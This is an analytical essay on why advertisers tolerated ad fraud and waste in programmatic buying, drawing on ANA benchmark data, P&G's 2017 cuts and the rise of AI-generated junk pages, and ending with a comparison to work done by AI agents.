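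The price argument can still hold when one campaign has more fraud than the buyer expected, because the buyer loses money only if it underestimates fraud on average. Suppose it expects 5 percent bots and buys six campaigns of a thousand impressions each, at $9.50 per campaign. Five have no bots and one has 30 percent, so the average is 5 percent. The buyer pays $57 to reach 5,700 people, which is exactly $10 per thousand people.

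Auctions make overpaying more likely, because buyers who underestimate fraud tend to bid the most. Suppose three advertisers would each pay $10 to show an ad to a thousand real people. Bots account for 20 percent of impressions, but the advertisers guess 5, 20 and 35 percent. Their average guess is right, but the one that guessed 5 percent bids $9.50 per thousand impressions and wins. If winners pay what they bid, it pays $9.50 to reach 800 people, or $11.88 per thousand. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced bidders can allow for it by bidding below their own estimates, but they have to learn how much lower to bid from past results, and advertising results are hard to interpret.

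Advertisers could also avoid guessing by paying only for sales. Schneier (2006) recommended this in *Click Fraud and the Problem of Authenticating People* because it would "change the rules of the game so that click fraud doesn't matter." Wilbur and Zhu pointed out that advertisers would then have a reason to hide sales from the search engine. Paying for sales also didn't eliminate fraud, because cheats could claim credit for sales that would have happened anyway, as Uber later said its ad networks had done.

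### How much fraud an ad network will stop

Advertisers can only respond to the fraud that gets past the ad network, and the network decides how hard to look for it. *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* (Chen, Kumar and Ray, 2026) models a network that can both make its fraud detector stricter and change what it pays publishers for the traffic it accepts.

Both tools affect honest publishers as well as cheats. Suppose a network pays $2 per thousand accepted visitors, and its detector wrongly rejects 10 percent of an honest publisher's visitors. The publisher receives $1.80 for every thousand who visit. If a stricter setting rejects 20 percent, the publisher receives $1.60, and the network would have to raise its rate to $2.25 to make up the difference. Otherwise the publisher may leave, and the remaining traffic will contain a larger share of bots. *An Economic Analysis of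 Online Ad Fraud Deterrence* therefore concludes that a network sometimes has to pay publishers more when it tightens detection, although higher rates also make cheating more profitable.

In the model, a dishonest publisher chooses the amount of fake traffic that earns it the most:

fake traffic = payment × (1 − share of fraud caught × (1 + penalty)) ÷ (2 × cost of faking)

The penalty for each fake the network catches is a fine, set as a fraction of the payment. If the fine is 5 percent of the payment, cheating stops only when the network catches about 95 percent of fakes.

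In a numerical example with invented values, the network catches 76 percent of the fraud from publishers it trusts and 83 percent from those it suspects. It wrongly rejects about 25 percent of honest traffic from the trusted group and 28 percent from the suspected group. To stop all the cheating, it would have to reject about 32 percent of honest traffic from both groups. The network leaves some fraud in place because stopping it would cost the network more than it would gain.

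Economists speak of an optimal level of fraud, which is usually above zero because the last cases tend to be the most expensive to catch. A firm should spend more on prevention only as long as each extra dollar saves at least a dollar. But the level that suits the network may not suit advertisers, since the network earns a margin on every fake it fails to catch.

Expelling dishonest publishers can even backfire. Chen told George Mason University that a network with fewer cheats may no longer need such strict detection, and that the remaining cheats may then commit much more fraud.

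The model assumes that advertisers pay less when fraud rises, so it can't show that they do. In its last step, advertisers multiply what a real visitor is worth to them by the ratio of valid traffic to the traffic they paid for. Chen and colleagues argue that advertisers can estimate this ratio for a whole campaign from their own data, such as what people do after clicking. If advertisers didn't notice the bots, the network would lose less by admitting them and would probably set a more lenient standard than it does in the model.

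Chen and colleagues show that a network may find it profitable to leave some fraud in place even when advertisers respond correctly. They concentrate on conditions in which some cheating survives and demonstrate several results with numerical examples, so they haven't shown that every network would do this. They also don't estimate how much fraud a real network would leave.

They also assume that advertisers can't set a different price for each publisher. That fits ad networks that place the ads themselves. Google once tried adjusting prices to publishers' performance, but it applied each adjustment to a publisher's whole account, so good sites got the same discount as bad ones in the same account. Advertisers that use a buying platform can bid differently on each website. But the average advertiser in the ANA's 2023 study spent only about $133 per site, which is far too little to learn what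 each site was worth from sales.

### Did poorer impressions cost less?

If prices fully reflected quality, advertisers that bought poorer impressions would pay less for them, and everyone would pay about the same for a good one. The ANA figures for the second quarter of 2026 allow a rough test.

| | Weaker half of advertisers | Stronger half of advertisers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per thousand impressions | $6.55 | $7.90 |
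| Share of impressions that qualified | 47% | 66% |
| Price per thousand qualified impressions | $13.80 | $11.94 |

The weaker half paid 17 percent less per impression than the stronger half, but 16 percent more per qualified impression. To match the stronger half's price per qualified impression, it would have had to pay $5.67 per thousand impressions, $2.23 less than the stronger half paid. The actual discount was $1.35, about 60 percent of the discount required.

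If Jounce Media's estimate is right, the lower prices on made-for-advertising sites made up for at most half of those sites' shortfall in sales. Both comparisons suggest that prices reflected only some of the waste, as one would expect if advertisers had a vague idea of what they were buying, though the ANA comparison is far from proof.

The ANA split the advertisers into two halves by the share of their spending that bought qualified impressions, and this created part of the gap it measured. Even if every advertiser had paid a fair price for the quality it expected, those with bad luck that quarter would have fallen into the weaker half and appeared to overpay.

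An impression that doesn't qualify may also be worth its price. In a separate analysis of connected television, the ANA found that the measured viewability of identical ad space ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the measuring technology. Some of the weaker half's spending may therefore have bought television ads that people watched. Only 0.1 percent of spending went to detected invalid traffic, so the figures are mainly evidence of whether prices reflected waste, not fraud.

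The first quarter of 2026 looks worse for the price argument. According to the ANA, the weaker half of advertisers paid $7.40 per thousand impressions, against $5.45 for the stronger half, and $19.04 per thousand qualified impressions, against $7.46. But the price gap had reversed within three months, so the averages probably depend a great deal on which advertisers were in each half and how much television they bought. A fairer test would compare the prices of good and bad impressions of the same kind, shown to similar audiences.

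The evidence is still enough to reject the claim that advertisers lost nothing. If they had lost nothing, luck and good ads that nobody could measure would have to explain the entire missing part of the discount, and neither would explain the prices on made-for-advertising sites.

### Shoplifting and stolen cards

Other businesses also accept some fraud and theft. A shop could prevent nearly all shoplifting by locking up its goods and searching every customer, but it would lose most of its sales. A bank that blocked every unusual card payment would turn away many honest customers, much as a strict ad network turns away honest publishers.

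But the shop can count what it loses. If its records show 1,000 shirts and it finds only 980, then 20 are missing, whether through theft or error. If a guard costs $30,000 a year and would reduce annual losses from $50,000 to $35,000, the shop is better off accepting the losses, because the guard would save it only $15,000. Banks can count card fraud because customers report charges they didn't make. Both counts are incomplete, but they usually rise when crime does, so the shop or bank can reconsider whether to keep accepting the losses.

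An advertiser gets no such warning about undetected bots. If their share rose from 5 to 30 percent, the advertiser's reports could look the same. The advertiser might happen to be at the optimal level of fraud, but it couldn't tell. The comparison with shops and banks therefore doesn't justify accepting undetected bots.

The argument that the price already reflected the problem works better for made-for-advertising sites, because an advertiser can add up what it spent on them and decide whether the low prices made up for the poor results. But most companies in the ANA's survey weren't counting the websites their ads ran on, so they couldn't have been making that comparison.

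## Why competition for cheap reach kept firms buying

Advertisers who couldn't tell which impressions were worth buying could still see which were cheapest, and large companies wanted a great many impressions. A maker of toothpaste or detergent can sell to almost every household, so it wants high reach, the number of different people who see its ad at least once.

impressions = people reached × average number of times each person sees the ad

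A hundred million impressions could mean two ads each for 50 million people or 20 ads each for 5 million. For a product that everyone uses, two ads each is usually better. Smith (2018) points out in *Is P&G down on digital advertising or just plain rational?* that a company that keeps the same budget but targets a group one fifth the size shows each person five times as many ads. The extra ads annoy people who already buy the product, and the company misses people who might start buying it.

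Procter & Gamble (P&G), the world's biggest advertiser at the time, made this mistake on Facebook. "We targeted too much and we went too narrow," its chief brand officer, Marc Pritchard, said in a 2016 interview (Alcorn, 2016). P&G later decided first how many people each brand should reach, then how much television and digital advertising that would take, according to AdExchanger's *P&G Is Slashing Marketing Spend*.

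Buying reach makes sense as long as the advertiser can count the people who see the ad. But the usual summary reports show the number of impressions, and bots can generate any number of those.

### Are there enough people?

Augustine Fou, a consultant who builds fraud-detection software, argues that advertisers can't buy huge volumes of impressions without buying fraud. In MarTech's *Is there any incentive to crack down on programmatic ad fraud?*, he says most people "visit a small quantity of sites repeatedly". Less popular sites therefore have too few human visitors to show billions of ads, and bots make up the difference.

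People spend most of their browsing time on relatively few sites. Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022), in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, used data from several hundred million Google Chrome users. Six sites accounted for 25 percent of page loads on Windows computers, and the top 10,000 for about 70 percent. In a Northeastern University study of 4,608 Americans, described by PPC Land (2026), the top 100 sites accounted for close to 70 percent of desktop browsing time.

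But sites outside the top 10,000 still get about 30 percent of page loads, which is a lot of human visits. Fou acknowledges in a piece for Mediastreet that people visit niche sites "once in a while". There are also enough people to see the 10 billion impressions he gives as an example. Spread over roughly 260 million American adults, that is about 38 ads each, or less than one a week for a year.

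The whole market is a harder test, because advertisers compete for the same people. Advertisers spent about $68 billion through automated buying in 2022, excluding connected television. At the ANA's average price of $2.66 per thousand, that would have bought 25 trillion impressions, or about 14 a day for each of the world's roughly five billion internet users. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018), a study of browsing at home, found that people using Chrome or Firefox on a PC viewed more than 30 pages a day. People could generate that many impressions if each page carried a few ads, though many of the pages they view belong to companies such as Google and Facebook.

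Fou's argument is stronger as a claim about price. When advertisers want more impressions without paying more for each, much of the increase will probably come from sellers such as bot operators and made-for-advertising sites. A newspaper can't double its readership just to meet demand for cheap ads, but a bot can load twice as many pages at almost no cost, and a made-for-advertising site can buy more visitors or squeeze more ads onto each page.

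Cheap sites could also be popular, however. In the ANA's 2023 data, the 500 busiest sites received 62 percent of spending and supplied 63 percent of impressions, while sites outside the top 3,000 received 16 percent and supplied 14 percent. An impression on a site outside the top 3,000 therefore cost about 16 percent more, on average, than one on a top-500 site. Made-for-advertising sites were both cheap and busy. The ANA listed only 4,500 of them, yet they accounted for about a fifth of impressions.

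Paying more didn't guarantee real ads either. Fortune (2016) noted that much of the fraud involved video because it commanded higher prices. Gordon and colleagues write that the *Financial Times* found fake FT.com ad space on 25 exchanges, and that there was 30 times as much fake video space as the newspaper really had.

### A year in the life of a price target

Suppose an agency has $100,000 to spend. Impressions on good sites cost $4 per thousand, and people see 70 percent of them. Junk impressions cost $1.50 per thousand, and people see 10 percent. If the agency buys only on good sites, it gets 25 million impressions, and people see 17.5 million of them.

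If the client insists on an average of $2.50 per thousand, the agency can buy 16 million good impressions and 24 million junk ones. Its report will show 40 million impressions, 60 percent more for the same money, but people will see only 13.6 million, or 22 percent fewer.

Pressure to lower prices often starts in the advertiser's procurement department. For the ANA's study, the investigations firm Kroll interviewed 35 people and found that the staff who negotiate with agencies have clear incentives to cut advertising prices. Agencies' performance pay often depended on how much they saved the client. An agency that promises a price of $4 may lose the account to one that promises $2.50, and the winner then has to find ads at that price. An agency consultant told Kroll that if one selling platform is 20 percent more expensive than another, "I will just cut it out".

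The agency sets the target in the buying platform, which finds impressions that meet it. A platform that refuses to sell junk impressions may lose business too. Shechter, in *Advertisers May Unknowingly Add To The Industry's Fraud Problem*, describes a platform that removes bad sellers and loses advertisers to competitors as its prices rise. He runs a fraud-detection firm and doesn't name a platform where this happened, but the agencies' behavior makes it plausible.

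At the end of the year, the agency reports that it met the target. AdExchanger notes that clicks from bots can make the campaign look even better. Procurement then asks for another 5 percent off. In the example, the agency would have to raise the share of junk from 60 to 65 percent of impressions, and to 70 percent the year after.

The ANA concludes that advertisers put cost before value. It cites interviews by Kroll, but these were mostly with companies that stand between advertisers and publishers, which had reason to blame their customers. It also cites low prices, since half of the impressions cost $3 per thousand or less, but 81 percent of the impressions were banner ads, which can be cheap even on good sites. The bonuses that advertisers paid their agencies for savings are better evidence, because they reward low prices regardless of what the ads are worth.

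### Two rival firms

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by behaving badly whatever the other does, although both would gain if both behaved well. Advertisers were in one only if a firm that stopped buying junk while its rival carried on would have ended up worse off.

Two hypothetical detergent makers, A and B, each spend $100,000 on the mixture of good and junk ads above. Together they earn $1 million before advertising costs, and each firm's share of that money is proportional to how many of its ads people see. Each firm could stop buying junk ads and either spend that $36,000 on good ads or keep it. The table gives their profits after advertising costs.

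| | Spending the junk money on good ads | Keeping the junk money |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm does it | $400,000 each | $400,000 each |
| Only A does it | A $463,000, B $337,000 | A $388,000, B $448,000 |
| Both do it | $400,000 each | $436,000 each |

A firm that moves its money to good ads gains $63,000 whether or not its rival has already done the same, so there is no dilemma.

If firms keep the money they save by dropping junk ads, they face a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that drops the junk alone saves $36,000 but loses about $48,000 of profit to its rival, because people did see a few of the junk ads. If both firms dropped it, each would be $36,000 better off, but either could then gain $12,000 by going back. The firms are competing over how much they advertise, and junk is part of that advertising. If the profit that depended on ads were less than about $744,000 instead of $1 million,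 even a firm that dropped the junk alone would come out ahead.

A firm that bought only good ads would report 25 million impressions while its rival reported 40 million, so it would appear to be falling behind even as it earned more. A lower count does real harm to an agency, which can lose the client before any ads run. Agencies can therefore face a dilemma even when the advertisers they work for do not.

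### Procter & Gamble's cuts

P&G tried both approaches, although not as a controlled experiment. From April to June 2017 it cut its digital advertising by more than $100 million, according to Fox Business' *P&G Cuts More Than $100 Million in 'Largely Ineffective' Digital Ads*. Other accounts put the cut at $140 million. In *PG Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, P&G's finance chief, Jon Moeller, attributed savings of about 0.9 percent of sales to the cut. That is about $145 million on quarterly sales of $16.1 billion, so the $140 million figure is probably closer.

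Moeller said the ads had either gone to bots or run in places that didn't help the brands. Because sales growth hadn't slowed, he concluded that the ads were largely ineffective.

If P&G keeps half of each sale as gross profit, $140 million of ads must bring in $280 million of sales to pay for themselves, or 1.7 percent of the quarter's sales. P&G (2017) reported that organic sales, which leave out the effects of currency changes and of buying and selling brands, grew by 2 percent. The canceled ads would have paid for themselves within the quarter only if running them had raised that growth to almost 4 percent, in markets that P&G said were growing by about 2.5 percent.

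This suggests that the ads were not paying for themselves quickly, though they may have had slower effects. Hollis (2017), in *Why did sales not decline after P&G's digital cuts?*, notes that people buy many of P&G's products out of habit and may take time to respond. Some rivals had also reduced their advertising, including Unilever, whose sales rose. P&G's cuts were therefore not a proper test of the dilemma, which would require one firm to cut alone.

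Other things also affected sales. P&G had cut the price of Gillette razors in the United States that April, and the volume of shaving products it sold in North America then grew for the first time in nine quarters. The company's next quarterly results disappointed shareholders, but Fortune (2017) summed them up as "More of the same", which does not suggest a collapse.

P&G appears at first to have kept the money it cut from digital advertising. Its advertising spending fell by $125 million to $7.12 billion in the year to June 2017. Spanier (2017), in *P&G global adspend falls to 11-year low after digital cuts*, writes that spending would have been roughly unchanged without the digital cut. Later, the company moved money to other media instead. Cavale reported for Reuters that P&G cut digital spending by $200 million over 2017, including cuts of 20 to 50 percent in its spending with several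 big media companies. A spokeswoman said P&G had not reduced its total media spending and had put the money into television, audio, e-commerce media and other areas to increase its reach.

Cavale also writes that the cuts continued "at the same rate" after June. At $100 million a quarter, they would have totaled at least $300 million by December, so P&G may have meant another $100 million over six months.

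Pritchard said that in 2017 P&G cut media waste by 20 percent while increasing reach by 10 percent, according to Forrester's *Three Things I Never Expected Marc Pritchard To Say*. The 20 percent covered all media, The Drum (2018) reported, and P&G (2019) credited its own consumer data and data scientists for both improvements, so cutting out bots can explain only part of the extra reach. Moving money to television could have increased reach even if people had seen every canceled ad. Pritchard told AdExchanger that P&G increased television advertising for some brands after testing whether it coincided with growth in particular markets. The results of those tests would be better evidence than the company's totals.

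P&G also had reasons to present the cuts as a success. The investor Nelson Peltz was demanding a seat on its board, and the company planned to cut $2 billion from marketing over five years, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Misplaced ads and bots lead to P&G cutting digital ad spend*. P&G denied that it had cut the ads to raise its profit margin.

Rodnitzky, who runs a digital advertising agency, warned in *P&G fought online advertising, and online advertising won* that withdrawing would let competitors take market share. He gave no evidence that this had happened. Moeller said on the July call that brands making up about two thirds of P&G's US sales were holding or gaining market share, compared with half of sales a year earlier.

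All of these figures come from P&G, but they show no sign that it lost sales to competitors, even in the quarter when it kept the money. A clean buyer's clearest losses were in its reports, which showed fewer impressions at a higher price each. If clean buyers lost sales, advertisers would have to act together, perhaps by agreeing on a common standard. If they only look worse in reports, one company can solve the problem by changing what it rewards. P&G's chief executive, David Taylor, told Dow Jones that the company would not follow "a formula of how much you spend or share of voice". Share of voice is a company's share of all the advertising in its market, so it rises with spending on junk as well as on good ads.

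P&G kept buying programmatic ads, and some years later it was moving money into them from untargeted television because it thought they delivered reach more precisely. Other advertisers kept buying too. MIT Technology Review's *Digital Advertising Takes a Hit* (2017) cites a forecast that US digital ad spending would rise from $83 billion that year to more than $129 billion in 2021.

### Advertisers with few alternatives

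A small business may be unable to drop its wasted ads and keep the rest. Suppose a plumber spends $1,000 a month on ads through a large platform and earns $1,300 from the jobs they bring in. If a fifth of the money goes to bots, getting rid of them would save $200. But the platform chooses where the ads run, so the plumber can only accept them all or stop advertising. Stopping would cost $300 a month, and rivals who kept advertising would probably get the jobs. In this case an advertiser who leaves does lose business to competitors, so it is reasonable to put up with the bots.

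Large advertisers depend on the same platforms for reach. Fou advises buying from real publishers such as the *New York Times*, because "That's where the humans are." In the Northeastern study, however, news sites accounted for only 2.5 percent of desktop browsing time, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, accounted for 35 percent. The study left out phones and work computers, but an advertiser that follows people to the sites they use most will advertise with Google more often than with a newspaper. PPC Land cites an estimate that Amazon, Google and Meta received 58.8 percent of US advertising spending in 2025.

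Advertisers who move to these platforms run less risk of buying space on an unknown website, but they also give up some control. In Google's Performance Max campaigns, for example, the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, and some pictures and text, and Google's software divides the money among search results, YouTube, Gmail and other websites. The ANA notes that the open web allows more independent measurement than closed platforms do.

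Without independent measurement, advertisers rely on figures from the company that sells the ads. Slashdot's *How Much Internet Traffic Is Fake?* quotes an account of a lawsuit in which small advertisers accused Facebook of concealing for a year that it had overstated how long people watched videos. Facebook said the overstatement was 60 to 80 percent, while the advertisers claimed it was 150 to 900 percent.

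P&G could press for better information because it spent billions. Facebook, Google and others updated their standards to reflect its demands, according to MediaPost's *Media Client of the Year*. Smaller advertisers have since gained some information too. Google now shows how much money it saved each campaign by blocking invalid traffic, and how much it credited back for bots it caught after billing, AdExchanger reports.

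## What happened when advertisers did act

In June 2023 the ANA reported that 21 of its members had spent 15 percent of their ad money on made-for-advertising sites. It followed up in 2024 with a benchmark, which it now updates every quarter, showing which losses advertisers got rid of once they knew about them and which they kept. Two years after the first report, the advertisers in the benchmark had almost stopped buying ads on made-for-advertising sites.

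### From 15 percent to about half a percent

The ANA's first benchmark covered 11 large advertisers that spent $211 million between January and May 2024, 4 percent of it on made-for-advertising sites, according to MediaPost's *Yippee-Ki-Yay, MFA* (2024). In the ANA's next study, that December, the average was back up to 6.2 percent, but the median advertiser spent only 1.1 percent, according to the World Federation of Advertisers' *ANA’s 2024 programmatic benchmark study* (2025). The share was 0.5 percent by the third quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

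The ANA says the share of spending that went to made-for-advertising sites fell from 15 percent in 2023 to 1.1 percent in 2024 and 0.5 percent in 2025, but these are three different measures. The 15 percent is an average, the 1.1 percent is a median, and the 0.5 percent counts only the spending on these sites that remains after the ANA subtracts fees, bots and ads that nobody could see or measure. The same method gave 10 percent in 2023, the $100 in every $1,000 from the original study. The 0.5 percent also covers connected television, which has no such sites and which ANA (2024) added partway through the series. On websites and mobile apps alone, the share was 0.7 percent. The fairest comparison is therefore between 10 percent and 0.7 percent, still a drop of 93 percent.

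The advertisers in the benchmark changed over those years, so part of the drop could come from more careful companies joining. But MediaPost reports that Jounce Media, which looked at the whole market, found that these sites' share of all web bid requests halved between June 2023 and March 2024. Bid requests are offers to sell ad space rather than purchases, but a fall that large suggests the change went well beyond the few advertisers that volunteered for the benchmark.

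Some advertisers barely changed. In the second quarter of 2025, two years after the ANA's warning, the median advertiser put 0.8 percent of its spending into made-for-advertising sites, but the highest share was 28.7 percent, according to the ANA. In the third quarter, the highest share was 27.4 percent.

### Why advertisers dropped these sites

Advertisers needed a name for the problem before they could easily tell agencies to avoid it. The ANA's description also gave people signs to look for: many ads and little content, ads that refresh every few seconds, visitors the site has paid for, and old, generic articles.

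Months after the ANA's first report, however, many marketers still hadn't heard of these sites, according to AdExchanger's *The ANA Releases Its Second Transparency Report*. Bill Duggan of the ANA concluded that "we can't simply drop a report" and that members needed training.

Advertisers could also get a list of sites to block. Deepsee.io's list now contains more than 160,000 websites, and the firm adds over 1,000 a month. An advertiser can give such a list to its buying platform, which then stops bidding on those sites, so the advertiser's staff don't have to visit them.

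Avoiding made-for-advertising sites was probably cheap. Joining the benchmark costs at least $12,000 a year, about 0.2 percent of what the average advertiser in the 2023 study spent in five months, not counting the work of getting the data. The sites supplied 21 percent of impressions at prices about 25 percent lower than elsewhere, so dropping them would have a more visible cost, raising an advertiser's average CPM by about 5.5 percent. A marketing manager could explain an increase of that size, especially when the trade press was running many stories about junk websites.

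Those stories also made it embarrassing to keep buying ads on made-for-advertising (MFA) sites. The ANA partly credits the press coverage for the decline in spending on them, according to AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA* (2024). The ANA's study may also have made the problem easier to admit, because after June 2023 a manager who found waste could point out that every advertiser in the study had paid for it too.

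All of this happened within about a year, so the fall in spending can't show which change mattered most. The losses advertisers didn't cut are more informative.

### The losses that stayed

The table shows where each dollar went, using the ANA's method of subtracting one loss after another. The last column includes television.

| | 2023, websites and apps | Third quarter of 2025, websites and apps | First quarter of 2026, everything |
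|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and data fees | 29.0% | 26.9% | 25.9% |
| Invalid traffic | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Non-measurable impressions | 15.0% | 12.2% | 16.2% |
| Impressions that failed the visibility test | 9.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Made-for-advertising sites | 10.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Qualified impressions | 36.0% | 47.1% | 43.3% |

On websites and apps, the share of spending that bought qualified impressions rose by 11 percentage points in two years, and 9.3 of those points came from advertisers spending less on made-for-advertising sites. Ads that failed the visibility test increased. Made-for-advertising sites are good at keeping ads on the screen, so some of the money that left them probably went to ordinary pages where readers scroll past the ads.

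ANA (2025) multiplied the 11 points by a market of $123 billion and announced that advertisers had recovered $13.6 billion. But that market includes television, and with television counted, the gain since 2023 was only three points, or $3.7 billion. Even that figure is right only if the rest of the market improved as much as the benchmark's volunteers did.

The same 2023 study identified and quantified both made-for-advertising sites and non-measurable impressions. Non-measurable impressions cost advertisers 50% more than the sites did, yet the share of these impressions has hardly changed. Publicity was therefore not enough to make advertisers act.

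One difference is that buyers disagree about whether non-measurable impressions are bad. A television ad fills the whole screen, and many advertisers are willing to assume someone is watching. To avoid these impressions, they would have to give up programs they want to advertise on. The ANA plans a separate standard for television because the current one may be too strict. The new standard could reasonably count some unmeasured ads as good, but the reported loss would then shrink without any advertiser buying differently.

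Fees are also hard to cut because an advertiser can't refuse to pay its buying platform the way it can refuse to buy from a website. It has to negotiate or find another supplier. Savings on one fee can also be offset by increases in others. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, selling platforms' share of spending fell from 14.7 to 12.8 percent, while the cost of audience data rose from 1.6 to 2.7 percent. Total fees fell to 23.7 percent by the end of 2025 but were back at 27.2 percent by the second quarter of 2026, according to the ANA.

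### Rules instead of reviewers

Advertisers regained some control without bringing back human review of impressions, starting with their contracts. In mid-2025, 39 advertisers had asked their suppliers for log-level data for the benchmark, but only 21 had received it. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025) reports that many in the industry suspected the middlemen of protecting their margins. By early 2026, 66 of 86 advertisers had their data. Half of the participants had signed contracts directly with suppliers by autumn 2025, so they no longer had to request records through an agency.

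They also bought more through private deals (known in the trade as private marketplaces). On websites and apps, these deals accounted for 65 percent of spending in the third quarter of 2025, up from 41 percent in the 2023 study. (The ANA's headline figure of 82 percent includes television, where nearly all buying is private.) Private deals reduced spending on made-for-advertising sites but didn't end it. These sites received 0.41 percent of the money spent through private deals, compared with 1.4 percent in open auctions.

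The median advertiser still used about 26,000 sites and apps in the third quarter of 2025, a less encouraging result. But the number of sites matters less than where the money goes, and only 5.6 percent of spending went to sites outside the top 3,000, down from 16 percent in 2023.

People decided which suppliers to use, which sites to allow and what counted as an acceptable impression. Software then applied those decisions to billions of impressions.

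Kimberly-Clark, which makes Kleenex and Huggies, is the ANA's main example. The company got 45.7 percent more qualified impressions for each dollar, so it paid 31.4 percent less for each one. Its CPM fell by 20.1 percent, according to the ANA, so about three fifths of the improvement came from cheaper impressions and the rest from better ones. Prices across the benchmark fell by about the same percentage in early 2026, so some of Kimberly-Clark's improvement may have come from the market-wide fall in prices.

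There is less evidence that better impressions led to more sales. ANA (2026) cites advertisers that reduced their cost per conversion by nearly 40 percent after they started buying for quality, even when their CPM rose. The ANA chose these cases, though, and some of the people counted as conversions might have bought anyway.

### Stronger and weaker buyers

In the second quarter of 2026, the better-performing half of advertisers spent 52.3 percent of their money on qualified impressions, compared with 31.1 percent for the other half. Made-for-advertising sites don't explain this gap. In the previous quarter, for which the ANA gives a full breakdown, the better-performing half spent slightly more on these sites (1.1 percent, compared with 0.8 percent) and also lost slightly more to detected bots.

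The gap that quarter was 21.9 points. Non-measurable impressions accounted for 13.3 points, ads that failed the visibility test for 6.7 and fees for 2.4. Weaker buyers had therefore caught up on the loss that a shared list could prevent but were still behind on losses that each advertiser had to manage itself. If the weaker half also bought more television, people may have watched some of the ads counted as its losses.

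In the ANA's own figures, private deals made up 61.1 percent of the stronger half's spending and 62.2 percent of the weaker half's, although the ANA says the stronger half used them more. A clearer difference is that the stronger half used about half as many websites and apps.

The qualifying share for all advertisers together was 36.0 percent in 2023, 43.9 percent in 2024, 36.3 percent at the end of 2025 and 45.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The ANA calls the latest figure a record and attributes it mainly to more visible ads. But both halves had lower shares than in the previous quarter, when they were 54.0 and 32.1 percent.

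The total can rise while both halves fall if the stronger half's share of spending grows. If the ANA weights the halves by spending, that share must have grown from about 51 percent to 66 percent. If that share had stayed at 51 percent, the total would have dropped to about 42 percent instead of reaching a record.

At the end of 2025, the total was 36.3 percent, lower than the figure for either half (56.7 and 37.5 percent). Weighting can't explain this, so the ANA must calculate the total and the halves differently. A change of a few points from one quarter to the next is therefore poor evidence that any advertiser bought better ads.

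The group of advertisers also kept changing. The number contributing data rose from 35 to 66 in one quarter, and television's share of spending jumped from 30 to 44 percent in another. These advertisers volunteered, and most had to persuade their suppliers to release records, so they probably care more about waste than the average company. They spent $160 million in the first quarter of 2026, roughly half a percent of the ANA's estimate of the market. The fall in made-for-advertising spending is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but the smaller movements in the series may not be.

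### Worthless pages with excellent scores

While advertisers were blocking one kind of junk page, another became very cheap to produce. The verification firm DoubleVerify found a network of more than 200 sites that produced clickbait articles for about $2.25 each, according to PPC Land's *AI slop wins premium grades* (2026). At the benchmark's average open-auction price, a site would recover that cost after fees with about 850 impressions, though it would also have to pay to attract visitors.

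TAG (2026), working with the ANA, made the first careful estimate of how much money goes to what the trade calls AI slop: low-value pages that AI has mass-produced to earn advertising money, with little or no human input. The definition excludes articles that a person has edited and added to, as well as useful automated pages such as sports results.

The researchers analyzed spending from early 2026 in two ways. One firm used software to assess whole websites and put the share at 2.4 percent of open-web spending. Another firm examined individual pages, with people checking the ones it flagged, and found 1.3 percent. The share for individual advertisers ranged from 0.11 to 13.84 percent.

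Advertisers would have had trouble spotting these pages in their reports:

| | AI-generated low-value pages | Other pages |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewable ads | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Price per thousand qualified impressions | $7.08 | $6.15 |

The people who run these sites earn money only if their ads pass the standard checks, so they build pages that load quickly, can be measured and attract few bots. The checks don't measure whether a page is worth reading. An advertiser that set its software to look for viewable ads without bots would have steered money toward these pages and paid 15 percent more for them.

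The estimate overlaps with the figures for made-for-advertising sites, because 88 percent of the AI-generated pages also count as made-for-advertising. TAG writes that the two problems are about the same size, but it compares a share of open-web spending with the benchmark's 1.1 percent, which is a share of spending that includes television. Without television, the benchmark figure is about 2.1 percent. By that rough comparison, AI-generated pages account for between half and nearly all of the money still going to made-for-advertising sites.

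These sites may also help explain why that spending rose in early 2026. The ANA says they are a growing type of made-for-advertising site. But 31 more advertisers began contributing data that quarter, and they could have caused the increase if they hadn't yet cleaned up their lists of sites.

The existing lists don't include the other 12 percent of AI-generated pages. Those pages received only about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of open-web spending, far less than made-for-advertising sites received in 2023. Integral Ad Science, another verification firm, released a filter for low-quality AI content in May 2026, but at first it worked only on English text.

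### The conditions for action

Advertisers cut a loss sharply when the answer to each of these questions was yes:

- Can people recognize the bad items and agree that they are bad?
- Can software pick them out, so that nobody has to examine each one?
- Can the buyer drop them without a supplier's permission and without losing something it wants?
- Does someone at the company look worse for keeping them than for admitting to having bought them?

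Made-for-advertising sites met all four conditions after June 2023. Non-measurable impressions do not meet the first or third condition, fees do not meet the third, and bots that no detector catches do not meet the second.

Evidence from outside the benchmark supports the fourth condition. JPMorgan Chase reviewed the websites carrying its ads after one appeared on Hillary 4 Prison, and Uber found its useless ads because activists complained about its ads on Breitbart. In both cases, a political embarrassment prompted the search, and the company then found a much larger problem in its own records. P&G is a partial exception, since it blamed bots and poor placements for its cuts while an investor was pressing it to perform better. Embarrassment may therefore be only one way to make someone at a company answer for a loss.

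These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes were already known, so it isn't surprising that they fit. The AI-generated pages that today's lists miss are a better test. Few people would defend them, an advertiser can drop them without asking anyone, and filters for them have only just appeared. If this explanation is right, spending on these pages should fall sharply within a couple of years of good filters becoming common. If it doesn't, something else must have driven advertisers away from made-for-advertising sites.

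## Whether firms will accept similar losses from AI agents

Rijo's *Explaining agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model that starts from a goal, works out the steps and carries them out through many actions, without waiting for a person to approve each one. For example, a company might ask an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent opens the invoices, compares them with the orders, updates a supplier's bank details and sends the money. The company sees that the payments went out, much as an advertiser sees that its ads ran.

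Some of the reasons why advertisers tolerated their losses apply to this work better than others.

| Reason | Ad buying | Work by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny stakes | An impression costs less than a cent | Most errors are cheap, but a few could cost millions |
| Volume | Billions of impressions, far too many for people to check | Often few enough to check, but people get tired |
| Weak measurement | Sales figures hardly show the losses | A broken program crashes, but a poor market report can look like a good one |
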